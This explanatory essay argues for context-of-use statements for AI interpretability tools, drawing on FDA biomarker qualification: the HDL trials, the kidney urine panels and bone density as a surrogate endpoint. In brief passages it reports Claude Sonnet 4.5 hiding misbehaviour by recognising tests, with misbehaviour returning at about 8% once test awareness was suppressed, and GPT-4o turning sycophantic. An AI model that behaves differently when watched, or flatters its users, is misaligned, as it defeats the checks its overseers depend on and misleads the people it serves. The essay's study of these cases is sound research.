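# Context-of-use statements for interpretability tools, on the model of biomarker qualification

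## What is a context-of-use statement, and why propose one for interpretability tools?

A context-of-use (COU) statement briefly and precisely describes what people use a tool for and under what conditions. The term comes from drug development. When a research group wants drug companies to be able to rely on a new blood test or scan in their trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks exactly what the test is for, and the answer determines how much evidence the group must supply. The idea behind the rule is that a measurement is valid only for a particular use, and one that works well for one purpose can fail badly at another.

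Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, also produces measurements, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Suppose a researcher finds a component of a language model that becomes active whenever a conversation turns to flattery. That finding justifies an experiment, such as switching the component off to see whether the model flatters less. It is a much weaker justification for releasing the model because the component stayed inactive during testing. If the researcher has misread the component, the experiment wastes an afternoon, but the release could give every user a sycophantic model.

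### The case of HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and this cholesterol has long been called "good cholesterol". According to *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*, the reputation began with the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 2,815 men and women for 12 years and found that low HDL cholesterol predicted coronary heart disease independently of other risk factors. Larger studies found the same, so measuring HDL cholesterol helps doctors estimate a patient's risk. Drug developers also reasoned that raising it should prevent heart attacks.

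Four drugs built on that reasoning reached large trials. All four block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the carrier of "bad cholesterol". *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reviews the results. In a trial of 15,067 patients, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72%, but 93 patients died on the drug and 59 on placebo. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and the review attributes the extra deaths to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, so the trial is weaker evidence against raising HDL than the death counts alone suggest. Dalcetrapib provides a cleaner test, because it raised HDL cholesterol by about 25% without changing LDL cholesterol. Among 15,871 patients, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related events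 was 8.3% on dalcetrapib and 8.0% on placebo.

One of the four drugs, anacetrapib, did help. It doubled HDL cholesterol and cut major vascular events by 9% over four years in a trial of 30,000 patients. But it also lowered other kinds of cholesterol, and according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, researchers attributed the benefit to the fall in LDL. All four drugs would have counted as successes if they had been judged by HDL cholesterol alone. *Analytical Validation of Biomarkers is Not the Full Story*, an essay on biomarkers, uses HDL to argue that "there is no such thing as a 'good biomarker' in a vacuum."

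### Two kinds of validation

Medicine has settled terms for this, which the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) define in a shared glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). A biomarker is a measured characteristic of the body that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. HDL cholesterol is one example. The glossary distinguishes biomarkers from measures of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", so survival is not a biomarker. An assay is the laboratory method that measures a biomarker.

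Analytical validation means showing that a method's measurements are accurate and repeatable enough for the stated use. The working group adds that this "is not validation of the item's usefulness". Clinical validation means showing that a biomarker is related to the health outcome that matters for the stated use.

The cholesterol trials contain trouble of both sorts. Armitage and colleagues raise no doubt about the HDL readings. The laboratories measured HDL cholesterol, it really did go up, and patients did no better, so the gap was in clinical validation for that use. With LDL cholesterol the difficulty ran the other way. Trials of several classes of drug, together with genetic studies, have established that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, so the link to the outcome is sound. In the trial of a third drug, evacetrapib, laboratories reported that LDL cholesterol fell by 37%. Armitage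 and colleagues think the true fall was nearer 19%, because a protein that LDL particles carry fell by only that much. Here the marker was right and the measurement doubtful, and anyone who forecast the drug's benefit from the reported figure would have forecast too much. (The trial found no benefit at all, although a fall of 19% might have led one to expect about 9% fewer events.)

*Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, says that trials often run biomarker tests without the analytical step and then draw conclusions about patients that the tests cannot support.

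Qualification is a regulator's decision that anyone may rely on a biomarker within one stated context of use. For example, HDL cholesterol could in principle qualify as a way to pick high-risk patients for a trial but not as a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the health outcome. In the FDA's *Context of Use Transcript*, the agency's Shashi Amur explains that the context of use "drives the level of evidence needed".

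### What a sparse dictionary is

Applying this to AI requires some idea of what interpretability tools measure. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms that list through many layers to predict the next word. Neurons, each of which contributes one number, are the obvious units to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, so for some years most researchers looked for better units.

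A sparse dictionary is a trained set of directions that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features. The commonest type is the sparse autoencoder, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe in a short primer. Write *x* for the list of activations at one point in the text. An encoder converts *x* into a second list *z*, usually much longer, in which each number says how active one feature is. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from *z*. It does so by adding up the features' directions, each in proportion to how active the feature is, plus a constant. Call the rebuilt version *x̂*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

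$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between *x̂* and *x*. It is zero when the features rebuild the activations exactly, and it grows as the rewriting loses information. The term ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the feature activations, and keeping it small forces most features to zero. A larger λ yields fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without the sparsity penalty, a dictionary with more features than there are activations could copy its input, which would be uninformative. Some designs replace the penalty by keeping only the *K* most active features and setting the rest to zero.

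The features come out of training without labels. To label one, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, and ask what the strongly activating texts have in common. They can then check the label by having a language model mark new texts for the concept and comparing the marks with the feature's activity. Peng and colleagues reproduce a feature labeled "Byzantine Empire" that responds to passages in English, French and Spanish.

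The training formula, however, doesn't measure whether the directions the dictionary finds match human concepts or whether the model relies on them. Researchers hope that sparsity will achieve both, and the features are often readable. But a good score on the formula doesn't show what the dictionary is useful for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and came to regret using that score to guide its work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) ask "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" and say they learned far more by trying the dictionaries on concrete tasks.

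In medical terms, reconstruction error and label accuracy belong to analytical validation. Clinical validation corresponds to validation against outcomes, which means showing that a tool's reading tracks the model behaviour that matters for the stated use. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to nearly every passage about lying, in every retest, and so pass any analytical check. But it might respond just as strongly when the model summarises a spy novel, and not respond when the model itself misleads a user. The feature would then work very well for finding stories about liars but be useless for detecting a dishonest model, and further checks of the label would not reveal this problem.

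Researchers have recently questioned whether the field needs dictionaries at all. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold up, some of the work may move back to neurons. Researchers would still need to establish what a reading is good for, since a readable neuron is no more certain than a readable feature to track the behaviour someone cares about.

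### What an attribution graph shows

A dictionary lists the active features. Circuit tracing builds an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt.

It depends on a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to some part of the model and learns to produce that part's output. It can therefore replace that part, with readable features in place of neurons. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces every layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with transcoders. This takes three transcoder designs because the attention mechanism, which moves information from one word to another, needs different treatment from the rest.

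Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a version that leaves attention in place but fixes it at the pattern it had on the prompt. With attention fixed, one feature's influence on a later one equals the earlier feature's activity times a constant for the connection between them. The graph has a node for each active feature, each word of the prompt and each likely next word, and these products are the strengths of the arrows between nodes. Other nodes represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Researchers then prune the weak arrows because the full graph is too large to read.

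In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt whose answer was the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas, through features related to Texas, to the answer "Austin". This graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the researchers built it from a stand-in model and for one prompt only. To test it, they replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The result is decent evidence that the intermediate step was real on that prompt, but it provides little evidence about other prompts and none about whatever the error nodes conceal.

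### Safety cases

Uses of interpretability tools range from quick experiments to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated deployment. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case starts from one main claim, such as that a model working as a coding assistant will not sabotage its user's software, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on something people can check. A finding from a sparse dictionary might support one of the smaller claims, such as that the model has no hidden goal. If the finding is wrong, that claim and every claim that depends on it are less well supported.

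In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, considers how to judge the risk of a deployment if one's livelihood depended on it. Potts would base the core judgement on the work of teams trying to make the model misbehave, and use interpretability to support that work. But Potts expects such behavioural tests to "fall down" eventually as the stakes rise.

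### Wait for better tools, or use the ones at hand?

Many researchers think current interpretability tools are too unreliable to depend on for much. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about thirty researchers, that many problems "require solutions before many scientific and practical benefits can be realized". They treat any description of a component as a hypothesis until it is tested, and they think the theory behind current methods of breaking a network into parts is weak.

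One demanding test replaces a model's real activations with activations predicted from the written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that on tests of this kind "the strongest metrics we can come up with give a score of precisely zero". Gao takes this as a reason to keep pursuing full understanding, with stricter standards for what counts as a result.

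Potts wrote about safety in August 2025 that "I still don't have a success story to point to here". Potts's example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without examining its internals.

Others reply that interpretability has already had successes. Nanda and colleagues point to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction corresponding to this awareness from the model's activations, misbehaviour reappeared at roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues credit such results to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models".

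Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announces that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term programme of reverse-engineering models to work that should help within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work", partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is a good argument that the need is urgent, but it isn't evidence that a particular tool meets the need. The Sonnet result isn't evidence for sparse dictionaries either, because the direction that worked came from a simpler method, which the dictionaries failed to beat.

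The two camps are often answering different questions. Gao asks whether anyone can fully explain a model, while Nanda and colleagues ask whether anyone can use a partial explanation to do something. Even one team's judgment of a single tool depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues call sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but advise a researcher who already knows what to look for to build a dataset instead.

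Peng and colleagues turn this into a rule. When the concept is an input to the task, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, simple methods have tended to beat dictionaries. They think dictionaries excel when the concept is an output, as when someone asks what makes a headline attract clicks. This rule supplies most of a context of use, but it leaves out how much depends on the answer. A list of unknown concepts can be used either to start an investigation or to reassure a regulator.

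A context-of-use (COU) statement would specify what a tool is to be used for, so that people could settle whether it is valid one use at a time. Researchers could then accept a feature as grounds for an experiment while rejecting it as support for a safety case, and neither side in the debate over validity would have to concede on principle. They would still disagree about how much evidence each use needs, and it may be that no current tool has enough for the most serious uses.

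A context-of-use statement also doesn't resolve Gao's worry that when a method works and nobody knows why, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working". The statement can record which model and conditions the supporting tests covered, so that users can tell when they have gone beyond them, but it gives no assurance that the method will work on a model introduced after the tests.

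## How does the FDA tie evidence to a biomarker's stated use?

US drug law defines "context of use" as "the circumstances under which the drug development tool is to be used" in developing drugs and in the FDA's review of them. Biomarkers are one kind of drug development tool. The 21st Century Cures Act created this definition in December 2016, when it added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute on medicines. The FDA repeats the definition in its draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018).

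Qualifying a biomarker is voluntary. The FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* explains that the agency can also accept a biomarker within one company's application for one drug. Once a biomarker is qualified, any company can use it for the stated purpose and can measure it with a different test, as long as that test performs about as well as the one used to produce the original evidence.

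Qualification takes three submissions. The group seeking it first sends a Letter of Intent, in which it proposes the context of use and explains why drug developers need the biomarker. It then sends a Qualification Plan, which the FDA expects to cover how to interpret the biomarker, the laboratory and clinical evidence, and a timeline, with the statistical methods in a separate document. Finally, it sends a Full Qualification Package containing the finished evidence. The FDA reviews all three submissions but decides whether to qualify the biomarker only after reviewing the last.

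Because of this order, a group has to commit to a use before it finishes collecting evidence. This makes it harder to run a study first and then look for a use the results happen to support, although groups do bring in data from older studies.

### Writing the statement

The FDA prescribes a form for the context-of-use statement on its web page *Context of Use*: [BEST biomarker category] to [drug development use]. BEST, the FDA-NIH glossary, has seven biomarker categories. A diagnostic biomarker detects a disease, and a monitoring biomarker follows it through repeated measurements. A susceptibility or risk biomarker identifies people who may develop a disease later. A prognostic biomarker forecasts the course of a disease in someone who already has it, whereas a predictive biomarker forecasts who will respond to a particular treatment. A pharmacodynamic or response biomarker shows that a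 treatment has had a biological effect, and this category includes surrogate endpoints. A safety biomarker shows that a treatment is doing harm.

A biomarker's category indicates much of the evidence it needs. Two of the FDA's examples concern asthma trials. One is a predictive biomarker for enrolling patients who are more likely to respond to a new therapy in phase 2 and 3 trials, the later and larger stages of testing. The other is a prognostic biomarker for enrolling patients who are more likely to be hospitalized during a phase 3 trial, so that the trial has enough hospital admissions to compare. To support the prognostic use, researchers could measure the biomarker in patients and record who is later hospitalized. To support the predictive use, they would also need to know whether the treatment helps patients with the biomarker more than patients without it.

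The FDA's third example is a safety biomarker for detecting sudden drug-induced changes to the kidney tubules in male rats. A study in female rats would fall outside that stated use. The FDA also lets groups specify the disease stage, the phase of testing and the way the drug works.

Many submissions get this wrong. In January 2026 the agency published a list of ten recurring faults, the FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026). Here is an invented statement that has most of them:

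A new urine biomarker is meant to assess kidney health in patients with a range of conditions, to guide treatment and help companies explore drug candidates.

The statement does not follow the prescribed form, since it names no BEST category. It also defines no patient population, covers many diseases and combines several uses in one submission. One of those uses, guiding treatment, is outside the programme because it is a decision for doctors. Another, helping companies explore candidates, is an internal matter for those companies, and the statement does not connect it to any decision a regulator makes. The other three faults are in the rest of the letter, where a group may fail to give a scientific rationale, describe the disease, or show that the biomarker improves on existing tests.

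A better version would be "Safety biomarker to detect drug-induced injury to the kidney tubules in healthy adults in phase 1 trials". (Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a drug in people.) This version is much narrower than the first, but a study could now show it to be wrong.

### How much evidence is enough?

Under the FDA's 2018 draft guidance, a group first describes the need for the biomarker and states its context of use, then describes the benefits and risks of relying on it for that use. The strength of evidence the FDA expects depends on all of these.

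The need covers how serious the disease is and where current tools fall short. A biomarker can benefit patients in a trial, as when a safety biomarker reveals harm earlier, or drug development generally, as when better patient selection makes a trial smaller. To assess the risks, the group has to consider what would happen if the biomarker didn't track the outcome. If a safety biomarker misses a toxic effect, trial participants may be seriously harmed, and if it raises a false alarm, a company may abandon a good drug.

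The group can also propose ways to limit the harm. For example, the FDA suggests using a safety biomarker alongside existing safety tests. If a prognostic biomarker might lead researchers to choose the wrong patients, they could check partway through the trial whether they need to enrol more people.

When the benefits far outweigh the risks, or when good safeguards exist, the FDA says it may tolerate more uncertainty. It gives no formula for this, but some simple arithmetic shows why the bar moves. Let *B* be the benefit of relying on a biomarker that works and *H* the harm of relying on one that doesn't. Let *m* be the share of that harm that other safeguards fail to prevent, and *p* the probability that the biomarker doesn't work. On average, relying on it does more good than harm when

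$$(1-p)\,B > p\,m\,H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{B}{B + mH}$$

Suppose the harm is 20 times the benefit. Without safeguards, *p* has to be below about 5%. If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, *p* can be as high as a third. A larger benefit also raises the limit. Evidence lowers *p*, so a group with good safeguards needs less evidence. In practice nobody knows these quantities well, and the FDA's reviewers weigh them by judgement.

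The evidence consists of analytical and clinical validation. The FDA prefers studies designed in advance to test the link between biomarker and outcome, and it wants support from several independent sources of data. But it doesn't require clinical trials for every use, and in some situations published literature may be the only evidence available. It asks groups to write their analysis plan before they look at the biomarker data, and to account for the number of biomarkers they tried, since the best of many candidates will look good partly by luck.

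The FDA also recommends starting with a narrow use. A group might first qualify a biomarker for choosing doses. Drug developers would then use it and produce more data, and the group could later seek to qualify the same biomarker as a trial endpoint.

The agency sets no minimum score, such as 90% sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test catches) and 90% specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears). The right balance between the two depends on the decision. A team watching for kidney damage may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case, while a team deciding whether to abandon a drug may not.

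The outcome used for comparison can also be faulty. Researchers usually judge new kidney biomarkers against serum creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The FDA points out that creatinine is neither highly sensitive nor highly specific for drug-induced injury. If a new biomarker correctly detects damage too mild to raise creatinine, those detections would be counted as false alarms. A fixed pass mark could therefore reject a biomarker because it is more sensitive than creatinine. So the FDA also considers whether there is a biological reason for the link between the biomarker and the injury, and whether different kinds of study agree.

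The FDA writes in the draft that the lack of a clear and predictable framework had hampered biomarker development since 2007, when it set up the original qualification programme. A framework without numbers only partly fixes that, because groups still can't know in advance what will satisfy the reviewers.

### The 2018 kidney panel

The FDA's 2018 decision on a panel of urine biomarkers shows how little evidence can be enough for a modest use. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit that runs research partnerships, and the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) submitted the evidence for the panel before section 507 existed, so the FDA decided under its older procedure.

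Some drugs damage the kidney's tubules, which reabsorb useful substances from the fluid that becomes urine, and standard blood tests can be slow to show the damage. The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* explains that catching damage while it can still heal is especially important in healthy volunteers, because they get no medical benefit from a trial.

The context of use describes a composite safety panel that researchers use alongside the traditional tests, but not as a replacement for them, "to aid in the detection" of injury to the tubules. It covers "phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers", and only "when there is an a priori concern" that the drug may injure the tubules in humans.

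The panel combines six substances in urine: clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, NAG, NGAL and osteopontin. Researchers first divide each concentration by the concentration of creatinine in the same sample, because drinking a lot of water dilutes everything in the urine. Suppose that after a volunteer takes the drug, KIM-1 rises from 0.4 to 0.6 nanograms per millilitre, while creatinine falls from 1.0 to 0.75 milligrams per millilitre. KIM-1 per milligram of creatinine then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 nanograms. The fold change, which is the ratio of the value after the drug to the value before it, is 2, although the raw concentration rose by only half.

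The table gives invented results for all six biomarkers in this volunteer. The units are nanograms per milligram of creatinine, except for NAG, which is in enzyme units per millimole.

| Biomarker | Before the drug | After the drug | Fold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterin | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| Cystatin C | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| KIM-1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| NAG | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| NGAL | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
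| Osteopontin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The composite measure is the geometric mean of the six fold changes. Write *FC*ᵢⱼ for the fold change of biomarker *j* in volunteer *i*. Then

$$CM_i = \exp\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\ln FC_{ij}\right)$$

This is the same as multiplying the six numbers and taking the sixth root. Here the product is 4.5 and the composite measure is about 1.28.

Researchers then take the geometric mean across all the volunteers who received the same dose. If the other five in a group of six have composite measures of 1.10, 0.95, 1.40, 1.20 and 1.05, the group's mean is about 1.15. Researchers compare this with a threshold from a table, which depends on the group's size and on how rarely they want healthy people to exceed it. If the threshold were 1.12 (also an invented number), this group would exceed it. When a trial has a control group, researchers divide the drug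 group's mean by the control group's and compare the ratio with a threshold instead.

A value over the threshold means only that the group differs from the healthy people who supplied the reference data. The FDA lists kidney damage as one possible reason and tells researchers to look for causes outside the kidney too. The submission did not propose a level of the measure that would define injury.

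The FDA also states that the measure "is not qualified for individual patient safety monitoring". The arithmetic supports this restriction, because averaging can hide a large change in one person. Suppose one biomarker rises eightfold in one volunteer and nothing else changes in anyone. That volunteer's composite measure is the sixth root of 8, or about 1.41, and averaging over six volunteers brings the group's value down to about 1.06. The FDA therefore adds that a marked rise in a single biomarker or a single volunteer should also prompt further investigation, whatever the group's value is.

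### Why 115 people were enough

The human data came from two small studies. The first enrolled 89 healthy volunteers at one site, most of them white and overweight, and gave them no drug. Researchers analysed the 76 who had urine samples from both the first day and around day 20. This study established how much the measure varies in healthy people.

The second study involved patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, who had surgery and in most cases cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. It was designed to find the highest tolerable dose of the treatment, not to test the panel. The analysis used 39 patients, four of whom had surgery without cisplatin. Of the 35 who received cisplatin, 13 showed clinical signs of kidney injury and 22 did not. The patients' values fell outside the healthy range even before treatment, and the FDA took this as a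 reason to limit the qualification to healthy volunteers.

The panel is for spotting kidney injury in healthy volunteers, but neither study included a healthy volunteer with a drug-injured kidney. The FDA also notes that nobody had checked the thresholds on a second dataset, and that the submission didn't address how much one person's values change with diet, hydration or time of day. The best time to collect urine after a dose was also unknown, so a team might miss an injury by sampling too early or too late. To support the panel, the two organisations cited published studies of each biomarker, along with animal data linking five of the six to visible tissue damage.

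The FDA qualified the panel anyway, mainly because of how researchers would use it. Each of the six biomarkers had some value for detecting tubule injury, and volunteers would still have all the standard tests. The agency therefore judged the added risk minimal, which means that *m* was small in the inequality above.

This reasoning is sound when the panel is used to warn. If a warning is false, the team runs some unnecessary checks, and if the panel misses an injury, the volunteers are no worse off than without it. But the reasoning is weaker when a normal reading is taken as reassurance. The FDA notes that researchers often keep doses well below the level that harmed animals' kidneys, which can prevent them from reaching an effective dose. A normal reading on a sensitive new panel might encourage a team to raise the dose. The volunteers would then face a risk they would not have faced without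 the panel, with slower tests as the backup. The FDA's main protection against this is a condition that doses stay low enough to make kidney injury unlikely.

Companies seem to use the panel for reassurance that a drug is not injuring the kidneys. C-Path (2026), announcing a paper on the panel's use in early trials, reports that the biomarkers have informed decisions about doses and whether to continue with a drug. It also says they can "add confidence to the lack of a DIKI signal", where DIKI means drug-induced kidney injury. C-Path helped develop the panel and has an interest in its success, but nothing suggests that it misdescribes what companies do. Using the panel for reassurance relies on it more than "aid in the detection" suggests, and the two studies provide less support for that use.

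Eight years after the decision, the FDA is still collecting evidence on the same six biomarkers. In May, it asked companies and academics for data to measure how much the biomarkers vary within and between people, and how well they predict injury compared with conventional tests (Federal Register, 2026). These are largely the questions the 2018 submission left open.

### A second panel, and a rewritten statement

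The same two organisations have since sought to qualify a new panel of urine biomarkers for safety decisions about individual trial participants, a use the FDA had excluded in 2018. The panel has eight biomarkers, the original six plus albumin and total protein, according to Bioanalysis Zone's *FDA endorses urine biomarker panel for monitoring drug-related kidney injury risks*.

The proposed context-of-use statement covered people "with normal renal function". In its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* of 6 December 2024, the FDA objected that people can interpret this phrase in different ways. It recommended specifying adults whose kidneys filter at least 60 millilitres of blood plasma per minute, adjusted to a standard body size, and whose urine contains less than 30 milligrams of albumin per gram of creatinine. Albumin is a blood protein that leaks into urine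 when the kidney's filters are damaged. Under the original wording, two trial teams could have enrolled quite different people and both claimed to be within the context of use.

The FDA also added to the sentence that researchers should use clinical judgement as well as the standard tests, and that animal studies of the same drug should guide which biomarkers they measure and when.

The letter also shows that a new use can require more evidence even when the biomarkers hardly change. The earlier laboratory data supported conclusions about groups, and the FDA asked how they could support decisions about individuals. Random measurement errors partly cancel out in an average over several volunteers, but a decision about one person has to rely on that person's readings.

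When the laboratory kept KIM-1 samples frozen for up to 44 months, some readings rose by as much as 40% and others fell by as much as 60%. A reading that is 60% too low would make a true doubling look like a 20% fall. Red blood cells in the urine also changed the reading by 113% in a sample with a low KIM-1 level. The FDA asked for an analysis of how such errors add up. It also asked why the organisations had used clusterin samples up to 46 months old when their own tests showed that clusterin was stable for only three months.

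The organisations also wanted to be confident that specificity was at least 80%, meaning that the panel would correctly clear at least 80% of participants who had not taken a kidney-damaging drug. The FDA neither accepted nor rejected this target, but asked them to justify it.

The letter accepted the Qualification Plan, the second of the three submissions, so "endorses" in the Bioanalysis Zone headline is too strong. According to C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter September 2025* (2025), the final package would include two new studies and go to the FDA by the end of that year. In those studies, two panels of three experts judged from the biomarkers alone whether participants had kidney injury, and reached 99.5% consensus. This doesn't establish accuracy, because experts can agree and be wrong. According to C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter March 2026* (2026), the submission was now planned for the second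 quarter of 2026. The FDA's notice that May mentioned only the 2018 qualification, and no decision on the new panel had become public.

### Bone density as a substitute for fractures

On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified a biomarker for a much more consequential use, as a surrogate endpoint in phase 3 trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fractures. The biomarker is the percentage change in hip bone mineral density after 24 months, measured by a low-dose X-ray scan. A company can now show that its drug works by showing that bone density went up, without showing that fewer women broke bones.

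Bone density as a surrogate lacks the kidney panel's main safeguard. Trials that count fractures need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, while trials that measure bone density might need 500 to 1,000, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an account by the policy think tank IFP. The surrogate's large benefit is that it allows smaller trials, but these would record too few fractures to show that a drug doesn't prevent them. If a drug raised bone density without preventing fractures, that might be discovered only after many women had taken it for years.

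SABRE, the project behind the qualification, therefore had to supply far more evidence. According to the University of California, San Francisco, its final dataset covers 52 randomised trials and 160,000 patients. That is more than a thousand times as many people as in the two kidney studies.

The type of evidence mattered as much as the amount. Researchers had known for decades that women with low bone density break more bones. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016) describes a study of 9,704 American women in which hip fractures were about ten times as common in the quarter with the lowest density as in the quarter with the highest. HDL cholesterol also predicted disease in studies like this, but raising it with dalcetrapib did not help patients. For a surrogate endpoint, researchers have to show that when a drug changes the biomarker, the outcome changes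 with it.

A problem similar to HDL's arose with bone density. As IFP recounts, a trial found that fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone and makes it more brittle. The result damaged regulators' trust in bone density as an endpoint, even though the scans had measured density correctly.

SABRE compared trials to test whether drugs that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures. For both spine fractures and fractures elsewhere, at least one measure of bone density reached an R² above 0.65. Roughly, differences in bone density accounted for more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented fractures. People often cite 0.65 as a benchmark for a strong surrogate, but an R² at that level leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

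One way to deal with the rest is to require a large increase in density. In the status update, the project suggested a cut-off high enough that the probability of a fracture trial also succeeding would be well above 95%, "perhaps as high as 99.9%", because of the consequences of a wrong decision. Its early results suggested that a difference in density of more than 4–5% between the drug and control groups would be about enough. With a high cut-off, drugs that prevent some fractures but have a smaller effect on density would fail. The FDA's announcement does not specify a minimum increase.

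Another drug could, like fluoride, raise bone density without preventing fractures. Vilaca, Lui and Schini (2025) report in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that the relationship between bone density and fractures holds across drugs that work in different ways. This is reassuring about drugs like those in the 52 trials, but less so about one that acts on bone in a new way. For such a drug, the project proposed two further checks: animal studies showing that the new bone is of normal quality, and a randomised trial showing fewer spine fractures. IFP thinks the animal studies that companies must now do before testing a bone drug in people would have stopped fluoride.

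## How do laboratories scale the validation of an assay to its purpose?

The FDA's questions about frozen KIM-1 samples and stray red blood cells belong to analytical validation, and laboratories do most of that work long before anyone writes to a regulator. No laboratory tests every assay as strictly as it could, because samples and money are limited and a rough method is enough for a team that only wants to know whether a drug has any effect. Laboratories therefore practise fit-for-purpose validation, which means they choose how strictly to test a method based on the decisions its results will inform.

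Piccoli and Sauer (2019) give an example in *Scientific and Regulatory Considerations for the Analytical Validation of Assays*, a guide published by C-Path with contributions from FDA staff. Suppose people normally have 5 units of a biomarker and a rise of 2 units matters medically. A reading of 10, give or take 6, is then useless, because the true value could be anywhere from 4, which is below normal, to 16, which is far above the level that matters. If only a rise of 200 units matters, the same reading, with the same imprecision, is good enough, because it shows that the patient is nowhere near 205.

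### Four stages, and the way back

The phrase "fit for purpose" appeared in the nursing literature in 1978, according to *Sifting for gold dust in a mine of coal*, a set of National Cancer Institute slides on biomarker research. Lee and colleagues applied it to biomarker assays in 2006, in a four-stage scheme.

In pre-validation, the laboratory and the people who want the data agree on the purpose, choose a method and work out how to collect and store samples. Exploratory validation then checks whether the method is good enough to reveal large effects, for example when a company screens candidate drugs and no regulator will see the results. Advanced validation is for more important decisions, such as monitoring safety, distinguishing the effects of similar doses or applying for approval. During in-study validation, the laboratory keeps checking the assay on samples from patients, which may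 arrive clotted, mislabelled or in the wrong container. According to the National Cancer Institute's slides, 46–68% of laboratory errors arise before the analysis starts.

The stages form a cycle because an assay's purpose can change. A company might begin with an exploratory assay to see whether its drug affects a protein at all. If it does, the company may want to use that protein to choose doses, and the laboratory then has to test the assay more strictly. The laboratory may also have to return to an earlier stage if in-study checks reveal a problem, such as samples decaying faster than expected.

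The slides illustrate the scaling with sensitivity, meaning the smallest amount an assay can detect. The team first states how small an amount it needs to detect. In exploratory validation it estimates the smallest amount the assay can detect, and in advanced validation it establishes that amount properly. On this reading of Lee and colleagues' scheme, a laboratory has to consider every characteristic of the assay at every stage and may vary only how certain it needs to be. Piccoli and Sauer are more lenient about early screening, for which they require no formal test of accuracy or precision. For an assay that helps a company select drug candidates, they ask for at least two runs (batches of samples processed together). Full validation takes six runs for the antibody-based methods commonly used for proteins, and at least three for mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

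Piccoli and Sauer complain that people too often label an assay "fit for purpose" without relating the level of validation to the purpose. According to the National Cancer Institute slides, early shortcuts can increase later risks, since a candidate biomarker that emerged from bad measurements may take years to discard.

*Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs* (Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues, 2010) starts from the international standards body's definition of validation, which requires objective evidence that a method meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". A laboratory must therefore agree with the users on what the assay needs to achieve, measure what it does achieve, and then compare the two. Checking performance against a standard list of limits without regard to the purpose can help to find faults, but it doesn't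 count as validation under this definition.

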